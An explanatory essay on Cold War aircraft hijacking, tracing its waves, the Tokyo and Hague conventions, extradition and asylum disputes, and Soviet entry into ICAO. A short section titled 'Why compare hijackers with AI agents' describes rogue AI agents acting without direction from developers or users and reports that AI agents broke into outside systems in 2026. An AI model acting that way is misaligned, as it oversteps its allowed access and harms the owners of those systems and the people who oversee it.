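# How Cold War rivals cooperated against aircraft hijacking, and whether rogue AI agents would unite rivals in the same way

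## Who hijacked aircraft during the Cold War, and which states were harmed

Aircraft hijacking is the seizure of an aircraft in flight by force or threat. A few cases date from before the Second World War. From 1947, people hijacked aircraft to escape from communist Eastern Europe, and between 1968 and 1972 there was a hijacking attempt somewhere in the world about every six days. Between 1963 and 1973, governments otherwise hostile to one another, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba, agreed on rules for dealing with hijacking, though not all of them joined every agreement. The agreements were the treaties of Tokyo (1963), The Hague (1970) and Montreal (1971), and a February 1973 accord between the United States and Cuba.

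### Hijacking and the law of extradition

Governments drafted all three treaties under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil air travel. The Hague Convention calls hijacking "unlawful seizure" and defines it more narrowly than everyday usage does. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a legal commentary, the offender must be on board, the aircraft must be in flight (roughly, its outer doors have closed), and there must be force, a threat of force or other intimidation. A crew that decides to fly somewhere else commits no offence under the convention, and neither does a passenger who bribes the pilot. Some of the best-known Cold War escapes were of this kind or close to it, so anyone compiling statistics has to decide whether to include them.

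An aircraft's state of registration is the country where it is registered, and that country's law still applies on board when the aircraft is abroad. So when a gunman forced a Czechoslovak airliner to land in Bavaria, Czechoslovakia had a claim to try him, but the Americans were holding him. To get him back, Prague needed extradition, in which one state formally hands a suspect over to another for trial. Extradition is usually based on a treaty, and such treaties commonly contain the political offence exception, the customary right to refuse when the crime was political. Santiago, in *Procedural Aspects of the Political Offence Doctrine*, attributes the controversy over this exception to the lack of an agreed definition of a political offence. Governments also disagree about which state should decide whether an act was one.

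A government can refuse to extradite a hijacker, or go further and grant asylum, which is permission to stay under its protection. A safe haven is a country where a hijacker can expect neither return nor punishment. West Germany was a safe haven for Czechs in 1950. Cuba looked like one to many Americans in 1969, although some of those who landed there went to prison.

### Five waves

| Period | Usual route | What the hijackers wanted | Whose aircraft they took |
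|---|---|---|---|
| From 1947 | Eastern Europe to West Germany, Austria, Italy | Escape from communist rule | Czechoslovakia, Romania, Bulgaria and others |
| 1958–61 | Cuba to the United States | Escape, first from the civil war, then from Castro | Cuba |
| 1961 and 1968–72 | The Americas to Cuba | Passage to Cuba, often to avoid arrest or military service | United States, Colombia, Mexico, Venezuela and others |
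| From 1968 | Europe and the Middle East to Arab states | Hostages to trade for prisoners; publicity | Israel, United States, Britain, Switzerland |
| From 1971 | Mostly flights within the United States | Ransom | Mainly the United States |

The first wave of hijackings began in July 1947, while communist parties were consolidating power in Eastern Europe. In *Aircraft Hijacking: Its Cause and Cure* (1969), the legal scholar Alona Evans counted seventeen successful hijackings worldwide in 1948–50 and linked them to the upheavals in Czechoslovakia and China.

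On 24 March 1950, three Dakotas of the Czechoslovak state airline left Brno, Ostrava and Bratislava on early flights to Prague and landed instead at Erding, an American air base near Munich. This account comes from the Free Czechoslovak Air Force's *They Flew to Exile 1950* (2011), written by an airmen's association that plainly sympathises with the escapers. The organisers had flown with Britain's Royal Air Force during the war, and some of them had heard that they were on a list for arrest. On the Ostrava flight, the captain held a pistol to the radio operator's forehead. The co-pilot, who had a pregnant wife and three children at home and meant to go back, asked for a hard blow on the head so that he could tell the secret police he had resisted. On the Bratislava flight, the whole crew was in the plot and nobody was threatened, so under the later Hague definition that aircraft was arguably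 never hijacked. Across the three flights, 51 passengers realised they were not in Prague only when they saw American fighters outside the window. Of the 85 people on board, 27 asked for asylum.

Czechoslovakia responded with stricter checks on passengers and two armed secret policemen on every flight of the state airline, one in the cockpit and one in the cabin, according to the Free Czechoslovak Air Force's *They Flew to Exile after 1950* (2011). Cuba also lost aircraft. In April 1958 the crew of a Cubana airliner with twelve passengers flew to Miami because Fulgencio Batista's government kept sending commercial pilots over territory held by Fidel Castro's rebels. Castro took power in 1959, and between that April and the summer of 1961 hijackers, often Batista's former agents, took twelve aircraft out of Cuba. Castro's government responded much as Czechoslovakia had a decade earlier, by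 placing soldiers on board, but they did little to stop the hijackers, and some attempts ended in gunfights in the air.

Hijackings from the United States to Cuba began on 1 May 1961, when an armed passenger on a National Airlines flight from Miami to Key West told the pilot to go to Havana. Two more hijackers had reached Cuba by August. Havana radio blamed the CIA for the loss of a Cuban airliner that July, and members of the US Congress accused Castro of organising the American hijackings.

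After that summer, hijackings almost stopped in the United States for six years, then resumed on a far larger scale. Brendan Koerner, who wrote a history of the period, told NPR (2016) that the early American hijackers wanted only transport to Cuba, where the US government forbade its citizens to travel. They had very different reasons for going. The hijackers who made the trip in 1968 and 1969 included escaped prisoners, a Black Panther, a sailor avoiding Vietnam, Cuban exiles, and a man who said he was tired of TV dinners and of seeing people starve. Several had a history of mental illness.

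For a while the American public treated hijacking as a joke. Evans opened her 1969 article with a newspaper cartoon in which a passenger notices that the stewardesses have changed into Cuban costumes. She also reported that some 2,916 passengers and crew had been on hijacked American aircraft in nineteen months, and that most of the hijackers whose weapons the Justice Department had recorded carried guns.

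Palestinian groups changed the purpose of hijacking from reaching another country to taking hostages. On 23 July 1968 three members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist-Leninist organisation, seized an El Al airliner bound from Rome to Tel Aviv and took it to Algiers to hold the Israelis on board hostage. Under the resulting deal, Israel released sixteen Arab guerrillas, officially as a humanitarian gesture, and Algeria gave up the aircraft after about six weeks. The PFLP diverted a TWA airliner to Syria in August 1969 and took several Western aircraft to Jordan in September 1970.

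Hijacking for ransom was the last kind to emerge. Evans (1973), in *Aircraft Hijacking: What Is Being Done*, dates the first American hijacking for extortion to 4 June 1970, when a man forced a TWA flight to Washington, collected $100,750 and shot the pilot during his capture. The wave of ransom hijackings began on 24 November 1971, when a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner over Oregon with $200,000. These hijackers were more dangerous to the people around them than those who only wanted transport. In November 1972, for example, three fugitives on a Southern Airways jet threatened to crash it into the nuclear installation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Foreign governments did not always treat even ransom hijacking as ordinary crime. After two of the ransom hijackings of 1972, Algeria returned the money and gave the hijackers asylum.

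### How many, and against whom

Published worldwide totals for 1969, the worst year, range from 85 to 88, with the Commonwealth Secretariat giving 87 and Evans's yearly table giving 88. A common figure for 1968–72 is 326 attempts, while Evans's yearly numbers add up to 312. The totals differ largely because the compilers chose to include different incidents. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration counts a hijacking even when someone catches the offender before he gains control. Evans counts 30 successful hijackings for 1968 in her earlier article, but 35 hijackings in her later table, which includes unsuccessful ones.

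Even so, hijackings rose sharply in the late 1960s. Evans counts 6 in 1967, 35 in 1968 and 88 in 1969. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*, which draws on a separate database of airliner accidents, shows no more than ten in any year before 1968. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, count 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003. On either total for 1968–72, more than a quarter of those attempts took place in these five years.

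The United States suffered most, with 133 of the 312 hijackings Evans counts in 1968–72. Colombia came second in 1969, with fourteen attempts, many of them by people who admired the Cuban revolution. Communist states were victims too. Evans's list of other countries with five or more hijackings includes the Soviet Union with eight, Poland with seven, Czechoslovakia with six and Cuba with five, as well as Brazil and Mexico with ten each. In the eighteen months from January 1969, seizures, sabotage and armed attacks affected the airlines of 47 countries and killed 96 people.

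Hijacking affected the blocs at different times. Eastern Europe and Cuba lost aircraft first, when hijacking did the United States almost no harm and brought it defectors. Evans records only eight hijackings of American aircraft from 1962 to 1967, but twenty in 1968 alone.

### Asylum for some hijackers

Within a week of the Erding landings, Czechoslovakia demanded the return of eight of the escapers. The Gisborne Herald's *Prague Demands Return of Eight Who Left by Air* (1950) reported that, according to two Czechoslovak protest notes, they would stand trial for kidnapping and for endangering passengers who had not wanted to go to Germany. The charges fairly described what had happened to most of the people on board, but the Americans did not return the escapers.

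The US State Department (1953) explained its reasoning three years later, in a secret telegram to its embassy in Prague about another Czechoslovak airliner that had landed in West Germany. The embassy was not to raise extradition, but if the Czechoslovak side did, the embassy could reply that those who had stayed had freely asked for asylum and that no state has a legal duty to return political refugees. The extradition treaty of 1925 did not apply to the American zone of Germany. Even where it did apply, it excluded political crimes and let the state receiving a request judge what was political. The United States had also never recognised a duty to extradite without a treaty. Each argument was legally respectable, but together they meant that no Czechoslovak request could succeed.

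The hijackers stayed, but the aircraft went back to Czechoslovakia, where it was registered. A Czechoslovak crew could enter the American zone and fly it home once Prague had paid for storage and maintenance.

The Swiss Federal Tribunal reached a similar result in *In re Kavic, Bjelanovic and Arsenijevic* (1952). Three crew members of a Yugoslav airliner had restrained their colleagues and diverted the flight to Switzerland. Yugoslavia sought their extradition for this, as well as for endangering public transport and misappropriating the aircraft. These were common crimes with a political motive, so the judges had to decide whether the criminal or the political element predominated. Earlier Swiss decisions had reserved the political offence exception for people engaged in a struggle for political power, but the Tribunal dropped that requirement. It reasoned that opponents of a totalitarian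 state have no such struggle to join, so fleeing deserves asylum as much as fighting once did. The purpose still had to be important enough to excuse the harm. The Tribunal found that the offences against the rest of the crew were "not very serious", while the men's freedom, and perhaps their lives, had been at stake.

Under that test, a killing would presumably have counted heavily against the hijackers. American practice was looser. In October 1960, a Cuban co-pilot and eight passengers took over an airliner in a fight that killed a guard. The United States gave all nine asylum and neither extradited nor tried them. Eleven months later, after the first hijackings to Havana, President Kennedy signed a law that made air piracy a crime punishable by twenty years in prison to death. The United States still welcomed hijackers arriving from Cuba.

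Communist governments also refused to extradite hijackers when they had the chance. Evans lists refusals by Cuba to Mexico and by North Korea to Japan, as well as by Denmark to Poland and by West Germany to Czechoslovakia. Any common rule would have to make governments prosecute or return people they regarded as refugees, for the benefit of governments they considered illegitimate. The United States accepted this only after its own airlines had become the main target. In 1969 a State Department official told Congress that no country should treat hijackers as simple political offenders, "whatever their motivation", an argument Czechoslovakia had been making since 1950.

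### Why compare hijackers with AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user directed. Such agents are comparable to hijackers, who also usually acted without orders, did harm across hostile borders, and led governments to suspect that a rival was responsible. Since AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the United States and China have had to consider whether such agents endanger them both, as hijackers eventually endangered both the United States and Cuba, or whether each country will mistake the other's rogue agents for an attack.

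## From returning the aircraft to punishing the hijacker: the Tokyo and Hague conventions

The Tokyo Convention, signed on 14 September 1963, was the first treaty to deal with hijacking. It required a country where a hijacked aircraft landed to return the aircraft and let the people on board continue their journey, but it left open what should happen to the hijacker. The Hague Convention of 16 December 1970 required a state that found a suspected hijacker on its territory to either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

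### Tokyo: the aircraft goes back

The Tokyo Convention grew out of a concern with ordinary crime. In 1950, when ICAO's Legal Committee began to study offences on board aircraft, an American court dismissed the case against Cordova, a passenger who had got into a fight while flying over the high seas and assaulted the captain for intervening. The statute covered crimes on board a "vessel", and the court decided that an aircraft was not one. The case appears in Volpe and Stewart (1970), *Aircraft Hijacking: Some Domestic and International Responses*. This is an insiders' account, since Volpe was then the US Secretary of Transportation and Stewart served on the American delegation at The Hague.

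British law had a similar gap. In 1956 a judge found that men accused of possessing raw opium on a British aircraft between Bahrain and Singapore had committed no offence, because the drug regulations applied only to acts in England. *Three International Conventions on Hijacking and Offences on Board Aircraft* (Lloyd Jones, 1982), a guide for Commonwealth governments, uses the case to show that to prosecute a crime on an aircraft, a state needs both a court with power over the aircraft and a criminal law that applies there.

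Article 3 of the Tokyo Convention therefore recognises that the state where an aircraft is registered may try offences committed on board, and requires that state to establish jurisdiction, the legal power to do so. Lloyd Jones notes that the state need not use this power. Other countries keep whatever jurisdiction their own laws give them, with no order of priority, so several might want to try the same person. Under Article 4, however, a country beneath the flight path may not interfere with the flight to enforce its criminal law except in five cases, such as when the offence affects its territory or security, or when the offender or victim is one of its nationals.

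Articles 5 to 10 concern the aircraft's commander. He may restrain a person if he has reasonable grounds to believe that person is endangering the aircraft or good order on board. He can order the crew to help him, but can only ask the passengers. He may put the offender off the aircraft when it lands, and he may deliver someone he suspects of a serious offence to the authorities of any country that has joined the convention. Article 10 protects everyone who acts within these rules from being sued for doing so. These powers are useful in a case like that of July 1961, when the captain of a United Air Lines flight and a passenger overpowered a drunk with a knife, but much less useful when a hijacker is holding a gun to the captain's head.

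Only Article 11 of the Tokyo Convention deals specifically with hijacking. It applies when someone on board seizes an aircraft in flight by force or threat, or is about to. Member states must take all appropriate measures to restore or preserve the commander's control. The state where the aircraft lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey as soon as practicable, and return the aircraft and its cargo to whoever is entitled to them. Volpe and Stewart credit these duties to the United States, which pressed for them because of the 1961 hijackings, and Lloyd Jones also credits Venezuela.

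The Americans thus obtained a rule in 1963 about getting aircraft and people back. It matched their own practice in Germany, where they had returned aircraft to Czechoslovakia and kept the escapers. Brazil had done something similar in 1961, after rebels among the passengers seized the Portuguese liner *Santa Maria*. According to Jacobson's *From Piracy on the High Seas to Piracy in the High Skies* (1972), Brazil gave the rebels asylum, and the ship went back to Portugal.

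The convention requires much less of a state in dealing with the hijacker. The landing state must make a preliminary inquiry and take him into custody if it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, but it may hold him only for as long as it reasonably needs to begin criminal or extradition proceedings. It must report its findings to the state of registration and say whether it intends to exercise jurisdiction, which it is free to decline. Under Article 16, nothing in the convention obliges it to extradite him. If the landing state does not need him for a trial or an extradition, Article 15 lets him travel on to a destination of his choice.

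### Six years without effect

To take effect, the Tokyo Convention needed twelve ratifications, the formal step by which a state binds itself to a treaty it has signed. Twenty-nine states signed, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* lists only seven that were bound by the end of 1968: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Philippines, Portugal, Italy and the Republic of China (Taiwan). The list seems to be missing Britain, whose ratification Lloyd Jones dates to November 1968.

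The United States, which had wanted Article 11, had not ratified either. Hijackings of American aircraft had become rare after 1961, which may explain the delay. Hijackers then took 51 American aircraft in 1968 and 1969. Volpe and Stewart attribute the American ratification in 1969 to this increase. That ratification brought the convention into force in December.

A few months earlier, Syria had shown that a government could imprison hijackers and still bargain over the return of passengers. When the PFLP diverted TWA flight 840 to Damascus in August 1969, the Syrian government imprisoned the hijackers but kept two of the Israeli passengers, whom it wanted to exchange for Syrian pilots held by Israel. The document summaries in the State Department's *Israeli Attack on Beirut Airport and Hijacking of TWA Flight 840* record weeks of approaches through Italy, the Soviet Union, the Red Cross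 and the United Nations. American officials admitted to one another that they had little leverage over Syria, and in mid-October they were still trying to get the two passengers released.

### The American plan for compulsory extradition

ICAO's Assembly had already concluded in September 1968 that Article 11 was not a complete remedy and asked for a study of other measures. A subcommittee of thirteen states met in Montreal the following February. JTA's *Icao Legal Subcommittee Drafts Convention Aimed at Stopping Airliner Hijacking* (1969) lists the members as Algeria, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Denmark, France, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Switzerland, Tunisia and the United States.

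The American delegation wanted to abolish safe havens. Under its proposal, a state would have to extradite the hijacker of a commercial airliner to the aircraft's state of registration, unless the hijacker was one of its own nationals. None of the other twelve states agreed, not even Israel, which had spent weeks in 1968 getting an airliner and its passengers back from Algeria.

The Americans' more modest proposals won little more support, according to a State Department official's letter to the Senate, which Volpe and Stewart reproduce. Only Colombia agreed that hijacking should not count as a political offence in extradition cases. Only Colombia and Nigeria wanted the new treaty to provide its own basis for extradition, separate from existing laws and treaties. The majority thought that states should make hijacking punishable and then follow their normal practice on extradition and prosecution.

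One rejected American idea resembles the rule that governments eventually adopted. It would have let a state refuse extradition if it believed that the requesting government had political motives, but the state would then have had to refer the case to its own prosecutors. The Americans intended such referrals for exceptional cases, while the final treaty requires them from every state that chooses not to extradite.

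The states that resisted had different reasons. For Denmark and Britain, compulsory extradition would have meant sending people back to the Polish or Czechoslovak governments they had fled. Denmark was willing to punish such people itself. Zbigniew Iwanicki hijacked a Polish airliner to Copenhagen in June 1970, and a Danish court sentenced him to six years in prison. Algeria wanted a hijacker's motives to count in his favour, and later gave this as its reason for not supporting the finished convention.

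Latin American governments disagreed among themselves. Colombia, which was losing aircraft to Cuba, gave the Americans more support in the subcommittee than anyone else. But Colombia and Mexico abstained when the eleven-nation Inter-American Juridical Committee voted on a draft treaty that recommended denying political asylum to hijackers, kidnappers and terrorists. According to JTA's *II Nation Committee Adopts Resolution to Suppress Hijacking*, Chile and Peru voted against the draft, while Argentina, Brazil, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Uruguay joined the United States in favour. Because the draft also covered kidnapping and terrorism, a government could have voted against it without wanting to protect hijackers.

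Meanwhile the United States used extradition treaties to pursue what it could not get from the subcommittee. In 1970 it signed new ones with New Zealand, France, Spain and Italy, among others. Poulantzas (1971), in *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, explains that Washington wanted these treaties to list hijacking as an extraditable offence and to establish a presumption that it was a common crime. Friendly governments could accept such terms with one another much more easily than with the Soviet bloc.

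### September 1970

In March 1970, ICAO's full Legal Committee approved a draft that was largely the same as its subcommittee's. It required states to punish or extradite hijackers, but still let them decide, as they traditionally had, whether to begin either kind of proceeding. Nine months later, the conference at The Hague adopted a considerably stricter text. The best-known event between the two meetings was the mass hijacking to Jordan.

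On 6 September 1970 the PFLP hijacked a TWA airliner and a Swissair airliner to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip near Zarqa in Jordan. A third group of hijackers took a Pan American jumbo jet to Beirut, where accomplices passed explosives on board, and then to Cairo, where they blew it up after the passengers had left. On an El Al flight, the crew killed one hijacker and wounded the other. A few days later, hijackers brought a British airliner to Dawson's Field.

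The TWA and Swissair aircraft alone had brought 305 passengers and crew to Jordan. The hijackers released about eighty women, children and old people, then demanded that Britain, Switzerland and West Germany free seven Arab guerrillas. They emptied the three aircraft and blew them up. According to the summaries in the State Department's *U.S. Response to Hijackings*, the PFLP still held more than fifty hostages, mostly Americans, after some 350 people had left the country. The three governments eventually freed all seven guerrillas.

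The rules agreed at Tokyo could not have helped much. Article 11 puts the duty to release passengers on the state where the aircraft lands, but the Jordanian government did not control the airstrip. In Poulantzas's view, Jordan was not responsible under international law for the detention, since its forces could not intervene without immediately endangering the hostages.

The hijackings produced some unusual agreement between the blocs. On the first day, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* instructed the embassy to ask for Soviet help if any of the aircraft reached Baghdad. On 9 September the UN Security Council called unanimously for the release of everyone on board. A day later, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Jordan* (1970) suggested that King Hussein could point to outrage in the Eastern bloc as well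 as the West. On 25 November the General Assembly condemned all hijacking "without exception whatsoever", a phrase that soon reappeared in the Hague Convention.

European governments had begun to move toward a strict treaty before the PFLP hijackings of September 1970. Early that year, after explosions on a Swissair airliner, which killed 47 people, and on an Austrian one, eleven European governments called for an emergency session of ICAO's Assembly. Some resistance remained after September. France and West Germany opposed an American proposal for penalties against states that sheltered hijackers, because of their relations with the Near East, according to Stevenson's *Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser*. The hostage exchange may also have made some governments warier, since it showed that a country with hijackers or guerrillas in its prisons could become the next target.

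Late that year a committee under John Irwin, a senior State Department official, sorted foreign governments by how unhelpful they had been. Irwin's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Under Secretaries Committee* to President Nixon describes France as an active opponent of American initiatives because it wanted to protect its ties with the third world. Belgium and the Scandinavian countries were unenthusiastic. Britain, West Germany and Japan supported joint action in theory but were reluctant to pay for it. Egypt had arrested the men who destroyed the jumbo jet but had not moved to prosecute them. Jordan had apparently made no effort to arrest the hijackers at Dawson's Field, and Lebanon had not arrested the accomplices who supplied the explosives at Beirut. The memorandum treats these failures as political choices, although it also describes the guerrillas as a serious internal problem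 for Lebanon's government.

### What the Hague Convention requires

Seventy-seven states met at The Hague from 1 to 16 December 1970. Communist China was not invited. On the last day, 74 states voted for the convention and none voted against it. Algeria and Chile abstained, and El Salvador's delegate missed the vote because of illness. Chile's representative explained that the government had just changed and there had been no time to get instructions. Fifty states signed the convention at once.

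Article 1 of the Hague Convention confines the offence to people on board who use force, threats or other intimidation. It also covers attempts and accomplices on board. Poulantzas noticed that the French version handed out at the signing omitted the reference to other intimidation, and it is still missing from the official French text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1973), *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*. On a strict reading, a hijacker who relied on subtler pressure would be guilty under the English text but might not be under the French one.

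Article 2 requires each member state to punish the offence by "severe penalties" but sets no minimum sentence. National laws at the time provided for about ten years' imprisonment on average, by Poulantzas's estimate, while courts usually imposed five to seven. American judges were harsher and had given hijackers 15 years, 25 years and life. Hijackers in the Soviet Union could face execution. Governments with such different ideas of severity could all accept the article because it did not commit them to a specific sentence.

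Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft that take off or actually land outside the state of registration. The flight need not have been planned as international, so the convention covers a domestic flight from Miami that is hijacked to Havana. If the hijacker escapes to another country, the main duties concerning him apply there, wherever the aircraft took off and landed.

Article 4 sets out which states must be able to try him:

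- the state of registration;
- the state where the aircraft lands with the suspect still on board;
- for an aircraft leased without a crew, the state where the company operating it has its main place of business;
- any other member state where the suspect is present, if it does not extradite him to one of the states above.

Delegates added the last of these at the conference itself. It requires even a state with no other connection to the hijacking to give its courts power over the case if the suspect is there. States have traditionally claimed that kind of power over pirates, and newspapers and legislators had been calling hijackers "air pirates" for years. But the law of piracy did not fit most hijackings. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas defines piracy as an act for private ends, in a place outside any state's jurisdiction, and normally by the people on one ship or aircraft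 against another. Most hijackers were already on board the aircraft they seized, often in some country's airspace, and many had political aims. Jacobson argues that the Hague Convention created a special statutory form of piracy to cover them.

Articles 6 and 9 of the Hague Convention keep the Tokyo Convention's rules on custody, inquiries and the return of aircraft. Article 10 requires member states to give each other the greatest possible assistance in criminal proceedings over a hijacking, which matters when the witnesses have all returned to their home countries.

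Article 8 makes extradition easier without making it compulsory. Hijacking becomes an extraditable offence under every existing extradition treaty between member states, and they must include it in future ones. A state that extradites only under a treaty may choose to use the Hague Convention as the legal basis if it has no other treaty with the requesting state. Extradition remains subject to the conditions in the law of the state that receives the request, and in many countries these include the political offence exception.

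The convention took effect on 14 October 1971, ten months after the signing. The first states to ratify it included Japan, Sweden, Israel and the United States, along with communist Bulgaria and Hungary. Cuba, where most hijackers of American aircraft had gone, did not join until 2001.

### Asylum without impunity

Article 7 of the Hague Convention contains its central compromise. A state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory and does not extradite him must submit the case to its competent authorities for the purpose of prosecution, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the offence took place. Those authorities must then decide as they would for any ordinary serious offence under their own law.

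Delegates had argued over this article more than most. The United States and, for its own reasons, the Soviet Union wanted the conference to treat hijacking as a serious crime whatever the motive, and never as a political offence. Fourteen states, including Britain, France, West Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland, proposed a joint text. The conference adopted a revised version, with Algeria and Tanzania voting against it. Thirteen delegations abstained, including Colombia, Chile, Panama, Tunisia, Kenya and Indonesia.

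Under Article 7, a minister may no longer release a hijacker simply because he approves of the cause or thinks the man had good reason to flee. The case must go to prosecutors, who may drop it if the evidence is weak, provided they would do the same in a comparable robbery or murder case. A court may acquit the hijacker, or convict him and treat his fear of persecution as a reason for leniency. The government may let him stay in the country before, during and after the proceedings. When John Rhinelander signed the convention for the United States, he accurately said that it deprived hijackers of "asylum from prosecution"; they could still receive asylum from being sent back. But he overstated the convention when he added that every hijacker would be either extradited or prosecuted, since Article 7 guarantees only that prosecutors will consider the case.

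Whether this is a loophole depends partly on what one expected from the treaty. The American position in February 1969 implied that it was, because if every country follows its normal practice, a hijacker can choose a destination where that practice will favour him. Irwin's memorandum provides some evidence for that worry. He observed that West European countries had given light sentences to hijackers from Eastern Europe, and presumed that the hijackers would not serve them in full. In September 1970 a West German court sentenced Rudolf Cihac to two and a half years and his wife Stanislava to eighteen months for forcing a Czechoslovak airliner to Munich. An Austrian court gave Pavel Verner one year for taking another to Linz. The government in Prague probably did not consider these severe penalties.

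The argument on the other side rests on what states were prepared to accept. None of the twelve other members of the subcommittee supported compulsory extradition, whereas nobody voted against the finished convention. In a statement quoted by Volpe and Stewart, Rhinelander described the conference's task as producing a treaty that was both effective and widely acceptable. Poulantzas also found very few cases in which a country had sent back a hijacker who asked for asylum, mostly between friendly governments without opposing ideologies. In 1970, for instance, Yugoslavia returned three men to Algeria, where they received sentences of six to twelve years.

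The freedom to refuse extradition therefore made a common rule possible. Denmark, West Germany and Austria could sign because Article 7 let them keep hijackers and try them, as their courts were already doing. The rule meant a larger change for states that had been letting hijackers go free. In a 2013 report on the duty to extradite or prosecute, the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, noted that every specialised convention against international terrorism since 1970 had included the same arrangement, and that states widely regarded it as crucial in the fight against impunity. Its popularity does not prove that it works, but governments evidently found it easier to accept than compulsory extradition. Its main weakness was that a state could follow every step of Article 7 and still give a hijacker a light penalty.

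### One hijacker under both treaties

Suppose a man with a pistol takes over an airliner registered in state A during a domestic flight and forces the captain to land in state B. He asks for asylum there. A requests his extradition, and B refuses.

If both countries belong only to the Tokyo Convention, B must return the aircraft and let everyone except the hijacker continue their journey. B must also investigate and tell A whether it plans to try him. B may say no, and it might have no law that would let it try him, because the seizure took place on A's aircraft in A's airspace. A has jurisdiction, but the hijacker is in B, and he can stay there if B lets him or go somewhere else.

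He might still end up in A if B did not want him. Article 14 allows a state that refuses to admit a hijacker to send him back to his own country or to the one where his journey began. Canada did much the same in March 1971, when immigration officials deported a nineteen-year-old American hijacker named Paterson and handed him to the US authorities at the border. According to Green's *Piracy of Aircraft and the Law*, the United States had not formally requested his extradition. But this power does not help A when B sympathises with the hijacker. When two Kashmiris took an Indian airliner to Lahore in January 1971, Pakistan immediately gave them asylum, and they later blew up the aircraft.

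Under the Hague Convention, B must already have made hijacking a crime with severe penalties, and its courts must have jurisdiction because the aircraft landed there with the suspect on board. If the circumstances warrant it, B detains him or takes other steps to keep him from disappearing. A's request for extradition now has a stronger legal basis, but B may still refuse it, for example by calling the offence political. If B refuses, it must send the case to its prosecutors. If they bring charges, A must help with evidence, including testimony from its pilot and passengers. If B convicted the man, imprisoned him for two years and then let him settle there, A would have no claim under Article 7, although it could argue that two years is not a severe penalty.

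If the hijacker crosses into state C before B arrests him, C must either extradite him or submit the case for prosecution, as B would have had to. The convention binds C only if C has joined it.

But B would break Article 7 if its government ordered the prosecutors to leave him alone because it admired his cause. A could demand arbitration and, if the two governments failed to agree within six months on how to organise it, take B to the International Court of Justice. However, Article 12 allows any state to opt out of this procedure when it joins, as Chile and Soviet Byelorussia did when they signed. If B has opted out, A can protest, but the convention gives it no way to force B into court or impose a penalty.

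## Why the Soviet Union and its allies supported the rules

The Soviet Union was still outside ICAO when the organisation's Legal Committee approved a draft of the Hague Convention in March 1970. In June, Soviet police arrested a group of would-be hijackers before they could take off, and in October Soviet citizens hijacked two aircraft to Turkey. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had joined ICAO, voted for the convention and become one of its three depositaries, the governments that receive other states' ratifications.

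### Leningrad and Trabzon

Most members of the group arrested in June were Jews who wanted to settle in Israel. They planned to seize a small Aeroflot aircraft near Leningrad and fly it to Western Europe. Cohen's 1978 article *Political Asylum and the Refugee Hijacker* reports that twenty people received prison sentences of four to fifteen years. The two organisers had earlier tried to get permission to emigrate. A court sentenced them to death, but they got fifteen years on appeal.

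These people were not hijackers under the Hague Convention's definition, because they had done nothing on board an aircraft in flight. The Soviet government could punish them under its own law without help. It needed help from other governments only when hijackers got out of the country.

On 15 October 1970, Pranas Brazinskas, a Lithuanian, and his son Algirdas hijacked an An-24 airliner on a domestic flight near the Black Sea coast. Nadezhda Kurchenko, a nineteen-year-old stewardess, blocked their way to the cockpit, and they shot her dead. According to NeMoskva (2024), a Russian news outlet, the hijackers fired 24 shots and wounded the commander, the navigator, the flight engineer and a passenger. The commander recalled that he had considered crashing into the rocks or the sea, but there were too many innocent people on board. He landed at Trabzon in Turkey, where the two men surrendered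 to the police.

Turkey refused to extradite them, according to a 1982 news agency report republished by Station HYPO, a website on naval intelligence history. A Turkish court tried them instead. Their lawyer, a former justice minister, argued that the hijacking was a necessary act in the struggle against the Soviet regime. The court sentenced the father to eight years and the son to two.

Twelve days after the Brazinskas hijacking, two students forced a five-seat Aeroflot aircraft to fly to Sinop, also on the Turkish coast. Turkey gave the students asylum but sentenced them to ten and thirteen years in prison. Both terms were longer than the father's sentence in the Brazinskas case, although the students had killed nobody. The aircraft returned to the Soviet Union on 12 November 1970, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The students went back voluntarily in December 1971.

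The American government saw these Soviet losses as part of the same problem as its own. In a secret memorandum to Nixon that autumn, Irwin grouped Turkey, a NATO ally, with Cuba, Algeria and North Korea as states that had detained foreigners or their aircraft, or had failed to act against hijackers. He included Turkey because it had held the small Soviet aircraft and had not finished dealing with the two men who killed a Soviet crew member.

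### Joining ICAO

The Soviet Union did not attend the 1944 Chicago conference that founded ICAO, and it stayed out of the organization for 26 years. It deposited its instrument of adherence in Washington on 15 October 1970, the day of the Brazinskas hijacking, and became a member on 14 November. The dates are in the United Nations treaty series entry *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971).

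The hijacking can hardly have caused a decision that took effect on the same day. Soviet membership had been a prospect for years. The Press' *May Join Air Organisation* (1967), a New Zealand newspaper report, predicted that the Soviet Union would join before the end of 1967. It noted that the country would have to disclose details of Aeroflot and its airfields, which may have deterred a government that kept such information secret. In June 1970, the month of the Leningrad arrests, Soviet representatives attended ICAO's emergency assembly on hijacking and sabotage, although the Soviet Union was not yet a member. Hijacking may therefore have hastened the decision, but the Soviet Union would probably have joined eventually anyway.

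When it joined ICAO, the Soviet government objected to two parts of the organisation's founding treaty. It called the definition of a state's territory, which included protectorates and mandates, a relic of colonialism. It also complained that the membership rules shut out some states, and argued that any interested state should be able to join. East Germany, which most Western governments did not recognise, was one of the excluded states. The Soviet bloc soon raised the same complaint about the hijacking treaty.

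### Condemning hijacking at the United Nations

The Soviet Union had taken a public position on hijacking even before it joined ICAO. In September 1970, Security Council Resolution 286 called for the release of the PFLP's hostages and asked states to take all possible legal steps against further hijackings. The Soviet Union, the permanent member with close ties to several Arab governments, could have vetoed the resolution but did not.

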